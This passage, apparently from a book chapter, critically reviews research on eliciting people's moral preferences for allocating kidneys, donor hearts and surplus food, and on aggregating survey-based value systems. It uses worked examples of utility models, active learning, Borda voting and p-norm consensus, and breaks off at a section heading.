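To simplify hard choices, many interviewees discarded small differences and then decided by the most important feature left. Others gave each patient points. One said that years of life came first, and that dependants mattered only if the years were close. This sounds like a sensible rule, but it can conflict with every possible utility function. Let "close" mean within five years, and take three patients:

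| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependants |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 14 | 1 |
| C | 18 | 0 |

A and B are close in age, so A beats B on dependants. B beats C in the same way. But A and C are eight years apart, so C beats A on age. These preferences form a cycle, so no assignment of numbers to the three patients can reproduce them.

Six interviewees were unsure of their judgements, and some wanted more information about the patients. Four changed their view of a feature while discussing it. One had said that working hours should not matter, then counted them as a sign of how well the patient would live after the transplant. This person had thought further, so it would be odd to call the earlier view noise. A model that averages the two answers gives half its weight to a view they no longer hold.

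People's accounts of their own reasoning are imperfect evidence. People may invent an explanation after choosing, and some interviewees confused how they decided with the policy they would recommend. When shown five decision strategies, many said that adding up weighted features best described their own, although they could say only which weights were larger. The interviews therefore show that people do not have precise weights in mind, but they are weaker evidence that a weighted sum predicts people's choices badly.

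### Choosing the most informative question

Few people will answer 600 questions. Active learning reduces the number needed by selecting each question based on earlier answers. It tends to select close calls because they reveal the most about a person's weights, but these are also the questions on which people change their answers.

Suppose Maya would trade one dependant for somewhere between 0 and 16 extra years of life. She first chooses between a patient with one dependant and a patient with none who would live eight years longer. Either answer halves the range, so four questions narrow it to one year. A question chosen at random would often fall outside the remaining range and add no information.

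Maya chooses the extra years when there are eight of them, and the dependant when there are four, six and seven. The procedure concludes that her figure lies between seven and eight. Two different histories could produce these answers:

- Her figure was always nine, and she misjudged the first question because it was a close call. The estimate is wrong by less than two years.
- Her figure was three at first, and the first question made her reconsider and raise it to twelve. The estimate is wrong by more than four years, and the procedure never again asks about anything above eight.

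In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) examined such problems using simulated respondents. They compared choosing questions at random with two active learning methods. One picks the comparison closest to the current estimate of the boundary between the respondent's two possible answers. The other is Bayesian and keeps a probability for each possible utility function, so an early answer need not permanently rule out any of them.

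Some simulated respondents simplified their preferences after a few questions, some made them more complex, and some replaced them entirely. When patients were described by few features, the Bayesian method recovered from all three changes and soon predicted better than random questioning. When there were many features and preferences changed drastically, both active methods did no better than random questioning and sometimes did worse, because they relied on earlier answers that no longer applied.

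The Bayesian method kept its advantage when respondents erred mainly on close calls, but when their weights varied from answer to answer, it was more efficient only if the variation was small.

Active learning also cannot correct for a model of the wrong form. When a simulated respondent used a decision tree and the learner fitted a weighted sum, the learner could at best find the weighted sum closest to the tree. When the mismatch was large, actively choosing the questions brought no benefit.

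The simulations do not show how often real people behave in each of these ways. The wavering that Boerstler and colleagues measured may be mostly the harmless kind that occurs on close calls. But four of the 20 interviewees changed their view of a feature within a single conversation, so designers should expect some early answers to become outdated. Repeating a few early questions at the end would at least reveal such changes.

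### Declining to choose

Most of these questionnaires require participants to choose a patient. Boerstler and colleagues note that a participant who switches between two patients may be indifferent between them, in which case the underlying preferences are stable. They add that the result still matters to the patients.

People may be undecided between two patients because they are indifferent, because they find the patients impossible to compare, or because they want to know more about them. If someone is exactly indifferent, one more month of life for either patient should settle the choice, so if it doesn't, the person was not indifferent. In all these cases, a random utility model fitted to forced choices can give a probability near one half of choosing either patient.

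In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) studied indecision by comparing people with large language models. Their 14 dilemmas, taken from a survey by McElfresh and colleagues, involve patients who differ in age, drinking and number of dependants. Nine vary a single feature, and five involve a trade-off. Each model answered the whole set 60 times.

The models mostly matched the human majority in favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers. They diverged on dependants. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, favoured patients with fewer dependants, unlike most people.

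Across all the dilemmas, 17.3 per cent of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2 to 6.2 per cent for eight language models released in 2024 and 2025. Dickerson and colleagues contrast human variability with the models' determinism, but the human figure measures disagreement between people, while each model's figure measures how often its answers differ from its own majority answer. The easy dilemmas in Boerstler and colleagues' experiment show that a single person can be just as consistent as a model. The comparison does show that asking one model many times is no substitute for asking many people.

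When the researchers let models express indecision, for example by choosing to flip a coin, the models did so rarely and much less often than people. The researchers then fine-tuned models on a small set of human decisions, training only a small number of additional parameters. This often brought the models' choices closer to people's and made them express more indecision, but it did not fully teach them to be undecided in the cases where people are.

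### Asking about outcomes instead of patients

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) argue that asking people which patient should get an organ confuses ends with means. Their participants instead compared the results of whole allocation systems on six measures. One system might achieve 10.4 years of life gained per donor heart and a 57 per cent transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities, while another might achieve 9.7 years and 63 per cent. The other four measures were survival on the waiting list, the share of patients transplanted within a year, the transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match, and the distance hearts travel.

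The researchers assume that each participant's utility is a weighted sum of the six measures. They justify this partly by proving that more general functions are impractical. If a utility function only has to rise whenever a measure improves, the number of comparisons needed to find the best outcome for a group can grow exponentially with the number of measures.

The method puts the measures on a common scale, then gives each set of results, or profile, and the participant's weights a length of one. The profile a participant likes best then points in the same direction as their weights, so finding that profile reveals the weights.

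The search has two phases. In the first, which lasts up to 30 questions, the algorithm tracks every set of weights that fits the answers so far. It picks a central set from this range and presents two profiles that would tie under those weights. Whichever profile the participant prefers, the answer rules out part of the range.

The second phase starts from a list of millions of candidate profiles, minus those the earlier answers excluded. The participant compares profiles from a small random sample until the algorithm can rank the sample. This ranking implies that many other candidates cannot be the favourite, so the algorithm deletes them without asking about them. It repeats this until few enough remain to compare directly.

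The researchers proved that the learned weight vector û lies within a chosen distance ε of the true vector u*:

‖û − u*‖ ≤ ε

They set ε to 0.05, which allows the two vectors to be just under three degrees apart. The estimated utility of any profile is then wrong by at most 0.05. The proof also bounds the expected number of questions, but it assumes that the participant's true utility is a weighted sum and that the participant never makes a mistake. In simulations with substantial noise, the distance could rise well above 0.05 but stayed below 0.35, or about 20 degrees.

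The 26 people who completed the survey came from academic communities, and 14 had doctorates. They answered between 17 and 74 questions, about 40 on average. Another 22 people quit, after eight questions on average, and the researchers excluded them. People who find such comparisons unnatural may have been more likely to quit.

Each participant then answered ten new questions. The learned weights correctly predicted 75.8 per cent of these answers, or 80.0 per cent without the ones marked "too close to call". The second figure rose to 93.6 per cent when the researchers also didn't count wrong predictions as errors if the model's utility gap was no more than 0.1. They describe this as nearly perfect agreement.

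The study's own guarantee implies that accuracy should have been higher. Two profiles are at most √2 apart, so an error of 0.05 in the weights can shift the gap between their utilities by at most 0.07. If the participants had met the assumptions of the proof, ignoring errors on pairs with gaps of up to 0.1 would have raised the accuracy to 100 per cent. About 6 per cent of the clear preferences therefore contradict the assumptions. The cause could be carelessness, a change of mind or a utility that is not a weighted sum. The study did not repeat any questions, so it cannot distinguish between these.

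Zilberstein and colleagues also tested whether language models could predict answers better than weighted sums by using the reasons that 13 participants wrote. The best language model predicted 79.2 per cent of these participants' answers, and the weighted sums predicted 82.3 per cent, a difference of four answers in 130. This is modest support for weighted sums as predictors. The researchers did not fit a function with thresholds, which seems the natural alternative given the kidney interviews. Thresholds may also matter less when a feature is a percentage of a whole population than when it is the number of children one patient has.

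### Averaging weights of length one

The researchers scaled each participant's weight vector to length one and then averaged the vectors. The scaling prevents people from gaining influence by answering more consistently, as they can when a system averages unscaled weights. The guarantee also holds for the average, which is within 0.05 of its true value if every individual vector is.

Other ways of giving everyone the same total would produce different priorities. Suppose one participant cares only about life years and another cares equally about all six measures.

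| | Life years | Each other measure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each vector scaled to length one | 0.70 | 0.20 | 3.4 |
| Each person's weights scaled to add up to one | 0.58 | 0.08 | 7.0 |

Both methods treat the two people equally in some sense, but the second gives life years twice as much weight relative to the other measures as the first does. The researchers acknowledge that one could use the second method instead.

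Minorities should lose less here than they could in the car dilemmas. Participants cannot give a measure a negative weight, so no two participants' vectors can be more than 90 degrees apart. Feffer and colleagues calculated that minorities lose the most at wider angles.

The participants put the most weight on life years (0.37 of the total) and survival on the waiting list (0.28), and the least on distance (0.04). The researchers then trained an allocation policy to maximise the averaged utility and tested it on US data from 2019. The trained policy achieved 95 per cent of the utility possible with perfect foresight, while the current policy achieved 66 per cent. A simple policy that always chose the patient with the most life years to gain reached 92 per cent, so most of the improvement over the current policy did not require weights for the other five measures.

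### What better models could fix

A modeller can accept most of these findings and still defend utility functions. Random utility models already allow for people answering inconsistently when two options have similar utility. Changes of mind are harder to model. A model could give later answers more weight, but a later answer may reflect tiredness as easily as further thought.

Richer utility functions can represent many of the interviewees' thresholds. A designer can record dependants as present or absent, or add a term that counts them only when the patient is young. These are still utility functions, but fitting them takes more questions. Six features form 15 pairs, and nearly half of the people who started the heart survey quit before the algorithm had learned even six weights.

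The interviewee who considered dependants only when the years of life were close poses a deeper problem. A model that takes both patients as input, such as Boerstler and colleagues' random forests, can reproduce this person's cycle. But it does not score each patient separately, so it cannot determine which of the three patients should come first, and an exchange algorithm that adds up recipients' scores could not use it.

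A model can also treat indecision as a separate outcome. The simplest version predicts "undecided" whenever the gap between two utilities is below some threshold. This suits a person who overlooks small differences, but not someone who readily prefers 11 years of life to 10 and has no idea how to weigh ten years against a dependant. When the model predicts indecision, the hospital must still give the kidney to someone, so the designer has to choose between a coin toss, the waiting list and a committee.

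The interviewees also had concerns that a better-fitting model would not remove. Thirteen of the 20 thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, some because it might be free of human bias, and one because following a computer's answer would spare them guilt. But 17 wanted it used cautiously and with substantial human oversight. Some feared that it would lack empathy, and one objected that AI systems "don't have my thought process". However, they were talking about AI in general, and the interviewers did not show anyone a model fitted to their own choices. Seeing one might have made them more or less favorable to using AI.

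## A food charity that lets models of its stakeholders vote

In a Pittsburgh project before the kidney interviews, people did see models of their own views and chose which of two would vote for them. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues spent a year building this system with 412 Food Rescue, a charity that redistributes surplus food, and describe the process in *WeBuildAI* (2019).

Shops and caterers call the charity when they have food that is about to expire. A dispatcher chooses a recipient, such as a shelter or a food pantry, and a volunteer drives the food there. On a busy day each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations and often chose whichever organisation came to mind, so 20 per cent of the recipients got 70 per cent of the donations. The charity wanted to spread donations more fairly, but donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so sending food to the neediest places could mean longer drives.

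### Who took part and what they weighed

The researchers worked with 23 participants: the three employees who oversaw the matching, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who answered together as one) and six donors. All but the employees had replied to an email from the charity.

The researchers described each possible match using eight factors: travel time, the number of clients the recipient served, access to fresh food in its neighbourhood, the neighbourhood's median income, the neighbourhood's poverty rate, the weeks since the recipient's last donation, the total donations it received over three months, and whether the food was a common type such as bread. They took these factors from earlier interviews with stakeholders. They left out the recipient's address and type because these might suggest its clients' race, gender or age and lead to prejudiced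 answers.

In a first session, each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two hypothetical recipients should get a donation. Thirteen participants later answered another 50 to 100 questions to update their models.

### Two models of the same person

Lee and colleagues fitted a Thurstone-Mosteller model with weighted-sum utilities to each participant's answers, as in the Moral Machine system. They interpreted these utilities as the participant's opinion of what benefits society rather than personal gain, so the utilities represent ethical preferences in Harsanyi's sense.

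A weighted sum could not represent everyone, because several participants favoured medium-sized organisations over both small and large ones. Adding squared terms captured this pattern but slightly lowered accuracy, probably because there were too few answers to fit the extra weights.

Participants could also write a model themselves by giving points to different levels of each factor, for example more points for a higher poverty rate. They tried their rules on a few comparisons and adjusted the points. Fifteen people wrote a model this way and compared it with the learned one.

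To compare the two models, the researchers labelled them X and Y, graphed them, and went through every test question where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Ten people chose the learned model and five chose their own rules. Four of those five said the learned model had picked up patterns they rejected or had weighed the factors less well.

The fifth, who worked for a recipient organisation, chose his rules over the learned model. The rules predicted 76 per cent of his answers and the learned model 90 per cent, so selecting the model by held-out accuracy would have gone against his choice. He thought policy should follow from principles, and he did not trust his own case-by-case answers.

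The two methods also gave different results for the same person. One employee emphasised travel time when making comparisons, because the questions reminded her of daily operations, but favoured poorer areas in her written rules. She finally chose the model learned from her comparisons as closer to what mattered in practice, though she found the rule-based one appealing as an ideal, so neither is obviously her true utility function.

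*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reports a similar experience from another resource-allocation project. The project's developer found that many stakeholders had very different priorities by the end of the process. Some had at first thought only of their own access to nearby resources. Models fitted to these stakeholders at the start would have kept voting according to their old priorities.

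### How well the models predicted answers

Before choosing a model, participants answered 50 new comparisons that neither model had used. Lee and colleagues give complete results for 14 people, including these:

| Participant | Learned model | Written rules |
|---|---|---|
| Employee whose two models differed | 92% | 86% |
| Recipient's employee who preferred principles | 90% | 76% |
| Volunteer with the least accurate learned model | 56% | 80% |
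| Average of all 14 | 83% | 78% |

Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, report an average accuracy of about 90 per cent for the same project but do not explain how they calculated it. The 14 people's results do not support so high a figure, since they average 86 per cent even when the more accurate model is used for each person.

These figures are a direct test of the utility models. Most of the models captured much of how their owners answered, but one volunteer's learned model did little better than chance. The study did not measure how often people would give the same answer if asked again, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error a better model could remove.

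The participants' choice between two models is a stronger test of acceptance than asking whether they liked a single model, because they saw a model's mistakes and had an alternative to it. But they could still have accepted the better of two poor descriptions. The eight people who left the study early never made this choice, and their learned models still voted.

### One donation, three voters

When a donation comes in, every participant's model ranks all the eligible recipients, and the Borda count combines the rankings. Suppose a shop offers some bread, and three organisations could take it:

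| | Travel time | Poverty rate | Last donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter | 6 minutes | 12% | 6 weeks ago |
| Pantry | 24 minutes | 30% | 9 weeks ago |
| After-school club | 54 minutes | 54% | 6 weeks ago |

To put the factors on a common scale, divide them by 60 minutes, 60 per cent and 12 weeks. An employee of the charity gives them weights of −3, 1 and 2, so the shelter's utility for her is −3 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Someone from a recipient organisation has weights of −1, 3 and 1, and a volunteer has weights of −2, 2 and 2. Their utilities are as follows, with Borda points in brackets:

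| | Employee | Recipient | Volunteer | Total, equal votes | Total, weighted votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter | 0.90 (2) | 1.00 (0) | 1.20 (1) | 3 | 111 |
| Pantry | 0.80 (1) | 1.85 (1) | 1.70 (2) | 4 | 108 |
| After-school club | −0.80 (0) | 2.30 (2) | 1.00 (0) | 2 | 48 |

With equal votes, the pantry wins. In the last column, the employee has 46 votes, the recipient 24 and the volunteer 19, which are the shares the project gave their groups, and the shelter wins.

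The employee barely prefers the shelter, but the Borda count uses only the order, so her small preference counts as much as a large one would. People also don't gain influence by answering more consistently, because doubling all of a person's weights leaves their ranking unchanged.

### Who gets how many votes

The participants decided how to divide the votes among the stakeholder groups. All but one thought that influence should depend on a stakeholder's role, and their proposals averaged 46 per cent of the votes for the charity's staff, 24 for recipients, 19 for volunteers and 11 for donors. They reasoned that the staff knew the whole operation, while donors had no further part once the food had left. Even the donors gave their own group the smallest share or tied it for the smallest.

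Each group's votes were divided equally among its members, so out of every 100 votes, an employee had about 15, someone from a recipient organisation had 3 and a donor had fewer than 2. The models of the eight people who left early had about a fifth of the votes.

Asking participants to set the shares makes this judgement visible, whereas the Moral Machine system's averaging hides it. The shares are still not neutral. Each participant's proposal counted equally in the average, so the choice of participants also affected how much power each group received.

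### Why the researchers chose the Borda count

The models sometimes predict a stakeholder's ranking wrongly, so Kahng and colleagues looked for a voting rule whose result such errors would seldom change. They assumed that each predicted ranking is a noisy copy of the person's true ranking, in which options close together are more likely to swap places than options far apart. They proved that if one option's average Borda score is far enough above another's, the chance that errors reverse the two shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows.

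Rules that follow the majority on each pair lack this protection. Suppose 55 voters rank A first and B second out of 40 options, while 45 rank B first and A last. If the models swap A and B for 11 of the 55, B appears to win 56 to 44, and such a rule picks B instead of A. Under the Borda count, B leads by 3,845 points to 2,145 on the true rankings and by almost the same margin on the predicted ones.

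The Borda count is stable here because it never followed the majority of 55 who prefer A to B. This stability will not reassure anyone who thinks the majority should win that comparison. The proof also requires errors to be independent, but a weighted sum makes the same kind of error about everyone who favours medium-sized organisations. The charity has few voters too, and because their shares are unequal, random errors cancel only about as well as they would among 12 equal voters. However, the models of the two employees with published results were 92 per cent accurate, so the most influential models were among the best.

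### Comparison with the dispatchers

Lee and colleagues ran the 23 models on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had allocated between March and August 2018.

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median donations per recipient | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one recipient | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the least-served half of recipients | about 5% | about 20% |

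The algorithm therefore spread donations more evenly and sent more of them to poorer areas, without making drives longer. Choosing recipients at random spread donations even more evenly, but did not favour poorer areas.

This comparison tests the whole process and provides little evidence about whether any utility function matches the person it represents. Models that misrepresented all 23 people could have produced the same table if they favoured short trips, poor areas and recipients who had waited a long time. The researchers did not compare the algorithm with a simple formula based on those three factors, so the benefit of modelling individuals is unknown.

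The simulation also gave the algorithm an advantage. It excluded recipients that were closed or could not take the type of food, but a real dispatcher also has to find one that answers the phone and wants the donation. In practice, the software would only suggest 12 recipients, and the dispatcher could still pick a familiar one.

In interviews, all the participants said that including several groups made the algorithm seem fairer and increased their trust. But one volunteer later trusted the charity less when she saw that its staff gave little weight to poverty and food access. She still considered the algorithm fair, because people had built it collectively. The study had no comparison group, and one donor said he trusted the algorithm partly because he had come to know the researchers.

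### What the charity used later

In 2019 the researchers planned to deploy the system and study its long-term effects. 412 Food Rescue has since adopted a simpler tool. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* describes Suggested Nonprofits, a feature of the software platform that the charity uses, and credits research with Min Kyung Lee, the lead researcher on WeBuildAI. The feature removes recipients that are closed or cannot take the food, then moves up the list those that are nearby and those that have waited longest. The description does not mention stakeholder models or voting. The feature does not use food insecurity data, because the data do not cover all the areas where the platform operates.

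The platform released the feature in 2024. Ridge, in *People Over Algorithms*, reports that the quarter of recipients with the fewest deliveries have since doubled their count. That is encouraging, but Ridge works for the platform and gives no comparison group. Recipients selected for unusually low counts would also tend to receive more later without the feature.

A newer system at the charity, *RescueLens* (2025), uses a language model to sort volunteers' written feedback but doesn't give them votes. It has analysed more than 1,200 comments since May 2025, and the organisers decide what to do about them.

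Ariel Procaccia, who worked on both WeBuildAI and the Moral Machine system, still teaches the food project as an example of virtual democracy. *Social Choice and AI* (Procaccia, 2026) then turns to generative social choice, which is meant for questions where nobody can list the options in advance. A language model uses a person's survey answers to predict how satisfied they would be with a given statement. It can also write new statements meant to satisfy many members of a group. Researchers no longer need to describe options by a fixed list of factors, but they still have to check the predictions against what people actually think.

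### Should 23 people decide?

The clients who eat the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that they generally do not know where it comes from and lack the experience to judge how a decision affects drivers, donors and other recipients. For privacy reasons, the charity also had no contact details for them. The researchers therefore relied on the recipient organisations' staff to represent their clients' interests.

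Experience does help with some of the questions. A dispatcher, unlike a passer-by, knows how an extra half-hour of driving affects the chance of finding a volunteer. But the researchers also had to explain the factors to the participants. They could have done the same for a group of clients, and said they intended to in the next version. Clients may also know things that other stakeholders don't, such as which food goes uneaten.

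All but one of the participants were white, which the researchers attributed to relying on volunteers. Recruiting more widely would not be easy, since a third of the participants did not finish the study. *The Right to AI* (2025) cites WeBuildAI as evidence that participation can align algorithms with local values, but warns that repeated consultation without tangible results may wear people out.

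*What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) raises the broader objection that aggregating preferences is not enough for democratic control of an algorithm, using school assignment in San Francisco as its case. WeBuildAI partly meets this objection, because stakeholders also suggested the factors and set the voting shares. However, they could not use their models to propose, for example, that the charity find more donors in poor neighbourhoods.

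The argument for informed voters is reasonable for a tool that advises a dispatcher about where to send bread, especially if the dispatcher would otherwise choose whichever organisation they remembered. But it supports giving the staff a say more strongly than it supports giving three employees nearly half the votes and the clients none.

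## Combining value systems taken from surveys

The food charity's models weighted facts about a delivery, such as travel time and the local poverty rate. Other researchers weight values instead, such as safety or fairness, so that one set of weights can inform many kinds of decision. Someone must then judge how much each option promotes each value, and two people who care equally about safety may still disagree about whether a curfew makes anyone safer.

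### From a ranking of values to a set of rules

Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues (2017), in *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations*, start with only a society's ranking of its moral values, without ties. An authority has a list of possible rules, knows which values each rule supports, and wants the best set of rules that can operate together.

The lowest value in the ranking gets a utility of 1. Every other value gets 1 plus the total utility of the values below it, so four ranked values get 8, 4, 2 and 1. A rule's utility is the sum of the utilities of the values it supports, and the utility of a set of rules is the sum of the rules' utilities.

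Their example is border control at an airport:

| Possible rule | Value it supports |
|---|---|
| All passengers may cross freely | Free movement |
| All passengers must register their passports | Safety |
| All passengers must fill in a form | Safety |
| Local passengers must fill in a form | Safety |
| Visitors must fill in a form | Safety |

Free crossing is incompatible with the second and third rules. The authority also may not adopt rules that duplicate each other, or narrow rules that together add up to a general one. If society ranks free movement above safety, free movement has a utility of 2 and safety has a utility of 1, and the best sets combine free crossing with a form for either locals or visitors, for a total of 3. If safety comes first, the best sets combine passport registration with one of those two forms, for a total of 4.

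The first result is strange, because a passenger who has to fill in a form is not crossing freely. It occurs because the example treats free crossing as incompatible with a form for everyone but not with a form for one group. Gaps in the list of conflicts can therefore lead the method to contradictory results.

The doubling numbers ensure that a rule supporting the top value outscores a rule supporting all the others, but this guarantee no longer holds when the scores of several rules are added. Three safety rules would score 3 and beat one free-movement rule, which scores 2, so an authority could change the outcome by dividing one safety measure into three. The ranking does not show how many safety rules are worth one free-movement rule, but the formula sets a number anyway, much as the fitted kidney scores implied that one patient was worth nine others.

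### What a value system contains

Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues take society's ranking as given. Three of them later worked on deriving a society's values from those of its members. *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2022) describes each person or country by a value system with two parts. The first is how much each value counts against the others. The second is a value grounding for each value, a function that measures how far an action promotes it, from −1 (strongly works against it) to 1 (strongly promotes it). For example, two mourners may both care about respect but disagree about whether it requires black or white clothes.

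The researchers used the European Values Study, a large survey of attitudes, to build value systems for 34 countries from two values, religiosity and permissiveness. Since 36 per cent of Germans said religion was important in their lives, Germany got a weight of 0.36 on religiosity and 0.64 on permissiveness. The researchers took the groundings from two other questions, about whether same-sex couples are as good parents as other couples and whether divorce can be justified. They used religious Germans' answers for religiosity and other Germans' answers for permissiveness.

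Both steps infer more than the survey data support. The 36 per cent is a share of people and does not show how strongly any of them weighs religion against permissiveness. Religious people's opinion of divorce also does not show whether they think divorce promotes religion. Taken literally, Denmark's religiosity grounding of 0.53 for divorce means that divorce does a good deal to promote religiosity there. Lera-Leri and colleagues say they intended the example only to illustrate the method, not to give realistic insights into European values.

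*Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) added a richer source, a 2020 consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. Each participant divided 100 points among six policies and explained their choices in writing. The organisers read the explanations and identified five common values: cost-effectiveness, protecting nature and the landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

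A method by Siebert and colleagues uses these answers to rank the five values for each participant. It starts with a table of ones and zeros that shows which values are relevant to which policies, then adjusts it to fit the participant's reasons. For instance, if someone supports energy storage because it encourages cooperation, their table gets a one for cooperation and a zero for cost-effectiveness under that policy. A value's score is the total number of points the participant gave to the policies it is relevant to.

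Suppose a participant gives the six policies 30, 40, 10, 20, 0 and 0 points:

| Value | Relevant policies that received points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 100 |
| Nature and landscape | 1, 2, 4 | 90 |
| Leadership | 1, 2, 3 | 80 |
| Cooperation | 1, 2, 3 | 80 |
| Self-determination | 1, 2 | 70 |

If the participant's reasons mention cooperation but not leadership, cooperation wins the tie.

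Researchers can also learn such weights from people's choices alone, but written reasons help to show why someone favoured a policy. However, the starting table has a large influence on the results. It marks cost-effectiveness as relevant to all six policies, so if a participant's reasons don't change that row, cost-effectiveness scores 100 no matter how they divide their points.

### The closest value system to everybody's

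To find a consensus, Lera-Leri and colleagues look for the value system that is closest to everyone's. For a single weight, such as the weight on security, they choose the number c that minimises

w₁ × |x₁ − c|ᵖ + w₂ × |x₂ − c|ᵖ + … + wₙ × |xₙ − c|ᵖ

Here x₁ is the first person's weight on security, w₁ is that person's influence, and p is a number the designer chooses, at least 1. The higher p is, the more a large gap counts compared with several small ones. As p goes to infinity, only the largest gap matters.

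Suppose three people with equal influence put weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 on security. The table compares three possible results, with the lowest figure in each column in bold:

| Consensus | Sum of gaps (p = 1) | Sum of squared gaps (p = 2) | Largest gap (p → ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | **0.8** | 0.50 | 0.7 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | **0.38** | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.41 | **0.4** |

With p = 1 the consensus is the median, with p = 2 it is the mean, and as p goes to infinity it approaches the midpoint between the two extremes. Other values of p give results in between, such as 0.46 for p = 3. Lera-Leri and colleagues use an existing algorithm that can find the consensus for any p.

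They solve this problem twice, once for the weights and once for the groundings. Combining them separately can produce a consensus that contradicts everybody's view. Suppose Anna and Ben both support a wind turbine in their village. Anna cares only about nature. She thinks that the turbine will help nature by replacing coal, but that the council is imposing it on the village. Ben cares only about self-determination. He thinks the turbine will make the village independent but will spoil the landscape.

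| | Weight on nature | Weight on self-determination | Turbine's effect on nature | Turbine's effect on self-determination | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Consensus | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The overall score is the weighted sum of the effects. Anna and Ben both give the turbine 0.5, but it scores −0.25 under their consensus value system and is rejected. This happens for every p above 1, because the consensus between two people is then always the midpoint. Combining their overall scores would avoid the problem, but it would not produce a value system that the village could apply to its next decision.

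### Does p run from utilitarian to egalitarian?

Lera-Leri and colleagues, following González-Pachón and Romero, call p an ethical principle. They regard p = 1 as utilitarian because it minimises the total distance between the consensus and the members of society. They regard infinite p as egalitarian because it minimises the consensus's distance from the person furthest away, much as Rawls's principle favours the worst-off.

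Whether p = 1 is utilitarian depends on how much people lose as the consensus moves away from them. If each person's loss is proportional to the distance, p = 1 minimises the total loss. But people may hardly mind small departures and strongly mind large ones. If the loss grows with the square of the distance, a utilitarian should choose p = 2, if it grows with the cube, p = 3, and so on for any finite p.

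The label suits the mean, which is the consensus for p = 2, better than the median, which is the consensus for p = 1. As in the Moral Machine system, averaging people's weights amounts to adding up their utilities if they agree about the groundings. The median doesn't reflect how strongly the minority feels. In the example with three people, it stays at 0.2 whether the third person's weight is 0.3, 0.9 or 1. The researchers also describe p = 1 as the majority's point of view, which is a better description of it.

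The egalitarian label is more accurate, but the person furthest from the consensus isn't necessarily badly off, and could be a wealthy landowner with unusual opinions. Infinite p also protects whoever is most extreme, however few people agree with them. If 98 people put a weight of 0.1 on security and one person puts 0.9, the consensus is 0.5. That person could move it to 0.55 by claiming a weight of 1, whereas with p = 1 the exaggeration wouldn't change the consensus.

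### What the two surveys gave

The energy consultation produced 795 individual value systems. This table shows the average position of each value in the consensus ranking, where 1 would be the top and 5 the bottom:

| p | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
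| 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| ∞ | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

When p is infinite, all five values tie, so the municipality would not learn which ones matter to its residents. As p goes from 1 to infinity, the largest gap between any participant's ranking and the consensus falls from three places to two, while the average gap rises by up to 8 per cent.

The groundings show the problem more clearly, because each participant's table contains only ones and zeros. With p = 1 the consensus contains only zeros, because no majority of participants considered any value relevant to any policy. With infinite p every entry is 0.5, because at least one participant had a one there and another had a zero. Both principles with philosophical names therefore give useless results here. The mean is informative. For example, it shows that 45 per cent of participants connected leadership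 with the policy of having the municipality take the lead, and 40 per cent connected self-determination with residents doing the work themselves.

These percentages fit poorly with the consensus ranking. Only 12 per cent connected cost-effectiveness with the most popular policy, the municipality taking the lead, yet cost-effectiveness ranks above leadership. This may be because the starting table treats cost-effectiveness as relevant to everything.

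For the European Values Study, the researchers first gave every country the same influence and then made influence proportional to population. The consensus weight on religiosity was as follows:

| p | Equal influence | Influence by population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 |

When countries are weighted by population, the European consensus favours permissiveness for p = 1 and p = 2 but religiosity for p = 3. Higher values of p move the consensus towards Georgia, where 94 per cent of people consider religion important. When p is infinite, population has no effect, and the consensus is the midpoint between Georgia and Czechia, which has the lowest share, at 22 per cent.

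The slight preference for religiosity in the top row is arbitrary. Religion is important to most people in 17 of the 34 countries and to a minority in the other 17. The two countries nearest the middle have weights of 0.48 and 0.51, and every weight between them has the same total distance to all the countries. With p = 1 and equal influence, the method therefore does not determine which value Europe prefers.

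Infinite p has a similar fault, since it can allow more than one correct consensus. The 2022 study reports a consensus of 0.234 for non-religious people's view of divorce, and the 2024 study reports 0.159 from the same survey. Both are correct solutions. Countries disagree most about same-sex parents, and that disagreement alone determines the largest gap, so the figure for divorce can vary without increasing that gap.

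Lera-Leri and colleagues advise plotting how the consensus changes with p to find the transition point, where the consensus is equally far from the results for p = 1 and infinite p. Decision-makers can then choose a p on the side they favour, for both the weights and the groundings. The transition point was near 3 for the energy consultation and between 2 and 3 for the European survey, so the same p can count as utilitarian in one dataset and egalitarian in another. The plots show officials the effect of choosing a given p, but not which side to favour. The researchers did not ask participants whether they accepted the resulting consensus.

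### Who chooses p?

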